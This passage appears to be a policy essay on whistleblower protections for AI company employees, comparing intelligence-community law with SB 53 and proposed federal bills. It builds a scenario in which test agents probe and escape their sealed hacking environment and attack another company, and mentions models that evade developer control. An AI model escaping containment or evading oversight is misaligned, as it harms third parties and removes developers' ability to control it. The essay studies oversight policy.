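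Suppose an OpenAI employee maintains the sealed environment where the company tests how well its agents can hack. In late May, the logs show agents repeatedly probing the only layer of software between them and the internet. She thinks a slightly better agent will get through and attack whatever it finds outside. Her manager adds an alarm but keeps the tests running because a product launch depends on them. On Monday 1 June, she decides to report the danger outside the company.

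She can't use the ICWPA, because OpenAI is not an intelligence agency and its product tests are not intelligence activities. If she had been running the same test for the NSA, she might have qualified. If her complaint had said that she intended to go to Congress, the ICIG would have had until 14 June to decide whether it appeared credible. If it did, the DNI would have had until 21 June to send it to the intelligence committees, before the attack in July. But if the ICIG had found it not credible, or had been unable to tell, she would have had to wait for security guidance, which has no deadline.

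SB 53 was in force by then and probably covered her, since containing the agents is her job. It also lists the right kinds of danger, including models that evade their developer's control and models that carry out cyberattacks without human oversight. But the danger must also meet a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. If she expects the agents to break into another technology company and copy some files, she has no reason to predict harm on that scale. She might if she thinks they could reach a hospital's network. Her protection therefore depends on how far she expects the attack to spread, even though she can hardly know how far it will, and the threshold gives her a reason to write a more alarming report.

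She would have a stronger case if OpenAI had promised in its published safety framework to isolate such tests, because she could then report a violation of SB 53. Congress could create a similar rule for every company. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for the FRONTIER Act to include language on containing AI systems, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). If the law required companies to contain the agents they test, an engineer could report a broken rule without having to predict how many people might die.

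Even with SB 53's protection, she could not have made anyone act before July. The state Attorney General has no deadline to act. If she had used OpenAI's internal process, the company would have had to give her a first update around 1 July and could have taken up to three months to tell its directors.

The AIWPA would have suited her best if Congress had passed it. She would not have needed to estimate casualties, and she could have reported her manager's decision to keep testing as a failure to respond appropriately. OpenAI could have argued that the alarm was an appropriate response, or that a break-in at a software company does not endanger public safety, but she would have needed only a reasonable belief to the contrary. If OpenAI had fired her on 15 June, she would have had until 13 September to complain to the Labor Department. If she had complained immediately and received no decision,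 she could have sued in mid-December. But the senator or agency that received her warning could have left it unread until after the attack.

### Which features are worth copying?

The deadlines are probably the most useful part of the ICWPA. Ganz and Koch say that potential whistleblowers stay silent mainly because they expect nobody to act. They point to the European Union's whistleblower directive, which gives authorities seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to provide substantive feedback. Three months may be reasonable for a fraud investigation but is too long for an imminent danger. Under the directive's deadlines, the engineer would have had an acknowledgement by 8 June and feedback by 1 September, well after the attack.

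Congress could take a faster timetable from S. 5601, a bill that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 29 September 2026. It would give the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers 72 hours to report any acute national security risk. The Secretary of Defense would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill covers reports by companies, not employees, and it aims partly to stop insider threats. If Congress used this timetable for whistleblowers, it would also need to specify that an employee who takes evidence to an authorised official is not an insider threat.

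Short deadlines can lead to bad decisions. Christopher Fox, the Intelligence Community Inspector General, had to decide one case on the fourteenth day without the records he had requested, and a reviewer in that position may be tempted to reject what he can't check. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act also doesn't require complaints of uncertain credibility, like the one about Gabbard, to go forward. An AI law could reverse this default by sending a report forward when time runs out unless the reviewer has found a good reason to reject it.

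Someone in Congress should also be responsible for reading the report. Under the AIWPA, an engineer could write to any of more than 500 members, and each might assume another was dealing with it. Congress has no AI committee equivalent to its intelligence committees. Lau and colleagues reported in December 2026 that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. A new group of House members, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, plans to assess AI incidents quickly and advise Congress. But a caucus is informal and cannot subpoena a company, so it would be more useful as an adviser than as the official recipient of reports.

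A named committee can still dismiss a report, as the two chairmen did with the complaint about Gabbard. Congress could require the recipient to send each report to the senior members of both parties at the same time, which would at least stop the majority from hiding it.

Some reports will contain details that are dangerous to share, such as a prompt that makes a model help design a pathogen. Like the person who complained about Gabbard, an AI employee could start with a short summary for most readers. The employee could put the technical details in an annex that only a few named officials could read, in a secure room.

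This would also address much of the companies' concern about trade secrets. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that a company's method of testing for danger might be a trade secret even when the finding is not. They also cite a federal rule on hazardous chemicals that already makes employers share trade secrets with people who need them for incident investigations and safety audits, though employers can ask those people to sign confidentiality agreements. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a response to the state's AI advisers, that a secure government office would benefit companies as well as whistleblowers, because secrets would be less likely to leak to competitors.

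Finally, an intelligence employee can still go to the committees if the inspector general finds her complaint not credible, provided she gets security guidance. AI employees need a similar right, because competent people often disagree about whether a model is dangerous. SB 53 and the AIWPA already let an employee choose among several recipients. If Congress creates a specialist office, it should not require employees to go through that office to reach the other recipients. It should also avoid the gap in the ICWPA that lets an inspector general end the process by deciding that a complaint is "not urgent". Committee staff would have to read some weak complaints, but this seems manageable if they are as rare as the urgent concerns the ICIG receives.

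### Which features should Congress avoid?

Congress should not copy the rule that complaints go through the agency head, because no company's chief executive can claim the President's control over secrets. The company should still hear about a danger early, since its own engineers can usually fix a fault faster than the government can. The official who receives the report could tell the company, leaving out anything that would identify the employee. In the Hugging Face example, a call to OpenAI's head of security on 2 June might have done more good than a congressional hearing.

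Congress should also avoid leaving reprisal claims to insiders, who made the final decision in the Ellard case. Agencies can argue that litigation might expose an operation. AI companies have a weaker argument for keeping claims out of court, because courts can seal documents that contain trade secrets.

The third mistake to avoid is creating a reporting channel long before protecting the people who use it. Intelligence employees waited 16 years after the ICWPA for detailed statutory protection. Congress could repeat this mistake with the FRONTIER Act, which would create a channel without protecting whistleblowers.

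If that bill passed alone, an employee's protection would depend heavily on where she worked. New York protects employees who report dangers that break no law, and so does Illinois, according to Bullock and Arnold's comments to California. Elsewhere, many employees would have to rely on a general rule against firings that violate public policy. Wilson and colleagues count 44 states with such a rule, but courts have required whistleblowers to identify a specific law their employer broke.

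### Where does the comparison break down?

AI employees can consult lawyers more freely than intelligence employees can. John Reidy had to write his appeal without a lawyer because the CIA would not give his lawyer a security clearance. An AI engineer's lawyer doesn't need one unless the evidence is classified, and federal trade secret law lets the engineer disclose trade secrets to a lawyer in confidence to report a suspected violation of law. But many employees don't know what their contracts allow. In an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee thought that using government channels "would have breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed with the company." A notice explaining employees' rights might help as much as a new procedure.

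Access to the courts is another advantage, but only if an employee can reach them in time. Wilson and colleagues describe the case of John Barnett, who reported safety problems at Boeing and then complained of retaliation under the law for airline workers. The Labor Department took nearly four years to investigate, and Barnett died three years later while still giving evidence. The AIWPA borrows that law's procedure, but it would let an employee go to court if the department had not ruled within 180 days.

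Companies can use equity as leverage much as agencies use clearances, but a court can at least award money for cancelled shares. Ganz and Koch think that employees can probably recover lost equity under existing case law, though they want Congress to say so. They also want fines to depend on a company's revenue. A fine of 1 percent of revenue, for example, would cost a large frontier developer more than $5 million, while the maximum under SB 53 is $10,000 per violation.

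AI safety staff find and report dangers as part of their normal work, and in some states an employer can argue that an employee who does this is just doing her job and is not a whistleblower. Ganz and Koch want AI laws to protect these reports explicitly. Otherwise the law might protect an accountant who reports a dangerous test result but not the researcher who produced the result and reported it.

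The most important difference is that nobody has the access to an AI company that an inspector general has to an agency. An inspector general can ask an agency for its files and report to Congress if the agency refuses. According to the Institute for Law & AI, no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, and California's emergency office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. An official who received the engineer's report would probably have had to rely on OpenAI to provide the logs voluntarily.

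Federal testing of models before release is also voluntary under an executive order Trump issued on 2 June 2026, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill in November that would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models and information about their safety tests before releasing the models. The bill might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents escaped during a test. A whistleblower law would work better if the recipient of a credible report could demand records and inspect the test environment immediately.

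### Who should receive the reports?

Congress could send AI reports through the ICIG, whose office already has experience with secret complaints. But Jay Clayton, the DNI, who forwards those complaints, now has a second job. On 4 October 2026, Trump named him to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and keep the United States ahead, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Clayton had already rejected calls to pause AI development. He also told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

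Clayton might handle such reports conscientiously, since he used to chair the SEC, which runs a large whistleblower programme. But an employee who thinks a leading American model is too dangerous to release would have to trust the person responsible for keeping America in the lead. This conflict already affects AI engineers on intelligence contracts, because urgent concerns they file with the ICIG go through the DNI. The force also includes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, an agency William Saunders suggested as a possible recipient of reports.

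#### A federal inspector general or a unit at CAISI

None of the main federal AI bills would create an AI inspector general. Inspectors general normally investigate the agency they work in, so Congress would have to give an AI inspector general new powers over private companies. As with other inspectors general, the official could report to both an agency head and Congress, and the President could dismiss them. Congress should therefore receive a copy of each serious report before the President can dismiss the official.

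CAISI has more of the necessary expertise because it already tests AI models. A unit there would serve much like the government technical expert whom Saunders wanted among the recipients of reports. It would need people who can repeat a dangerous test or examine how a company isolates its agents, and biologists for some reports. But CAISI relies on companies to volunteer their models, and they might stop cooperating if the office that tested their models also took complaints from their staff. The unit should therefore be separate from the testing programme or have its own legal right to information.

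CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which companies may be able to influence. Lau and colleagues summarise a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and the transfer may have been justified. But an employee would have reason to worry about reporting a powerful AI company to the same department.

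#### A state attorney general

California's Attorney General is elected, so neither the President nor the governor can dismiss him, but he may still feel pressure from an industry that matters to the state's economy. His office also has more experience with lawbreaking than with AI. A California Senate analysis describes the state's whistleblower hotline as being for people with information about possible violations of law, or of a company's duties to its shareholders, investors or employees. Hotline staff may not know what to do with a report of a danger that breaks no law, even though SB 53 protects the caller.

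An employee could also report to the wrong state office. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But FindLaw's copy of section 1107.1 does not list that office among the recipients of protected reports. A safety researcher who reported a danger that broke no law to that office, instead of to the Attorney General, might lose her protection.

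In their comments, Bullock and Arnold propose a dedicated hotline or office for AI reports, with procedures for receiving them, sharing them securely and acting on them. This would help with both problems if the state also hired enough technical staff. But it would mainly help employees covered by California law, and Congress could still override parts of SB 53.

#### An independent non-profit

The 2024 letter's signatories wanted a suitable independent organisation to receive reports alongside company boards and regulators. Two non-profits already offer something similar. Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative runs Third Opinion, which lets employees ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. Psst.org lets people deposit information and get help deciding what to do with it.

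Such organisations could connect employees who have each seen part of a problem. Wilson and colleagues, some of whom work for these non-profits, cite Boeing, where ten more employees came forward after the whistleblower Joshua Dean died. Each had seen safety hazards but did not know about the others. Two AI engineers who had each noticed one agent probing its test environment might likewise have a stronger case together.

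The government could not dismiss a non-profit's staff, but donors could influence the organisation, and many of the experts it needs may have worked for AI companies or own shares in them. A non-profit also could not protect employees from retaliation. Neither SB 53 nor the AIWPA covers a report made only to a non-profit, so an employee should go to one for advice and send the evidence to an official the law lists as a recipient.

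#### A public route as a last resort

The letter's signatories also wanted to protect employees who go public after other routes have failed, but Ganz and Koch advise American lawmakers not to include this protection. No official could suppress a public warning, but the public can't keep details secret, and a reporter would need expert help to tell a real danger from a misunderstanding. Some employees may go to reporters anyway. Another respondent in the survey that Wilson and colleagues quote thought anonymous disclosure to journalists "might be the most effective approach" for urgent concerns, but would have preferred a more structured channel.

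Congress could limit the protection to employees who have first told an official on the law's list and received no substantive reply within 14 days. They would also have to reasonably believe that serious harm was close, and could not publish details that would help someone cause it. Under this rule, the engineer who reported on 1 June could have announced on 15 June that OpenAI's hacking tests were not safely contained, without describing the weakness. OpenAI might have disputed this, and even a vague warning could have attracted hackers. But the warning would have given Hugging Face and other companies a few weeks to check their defences.
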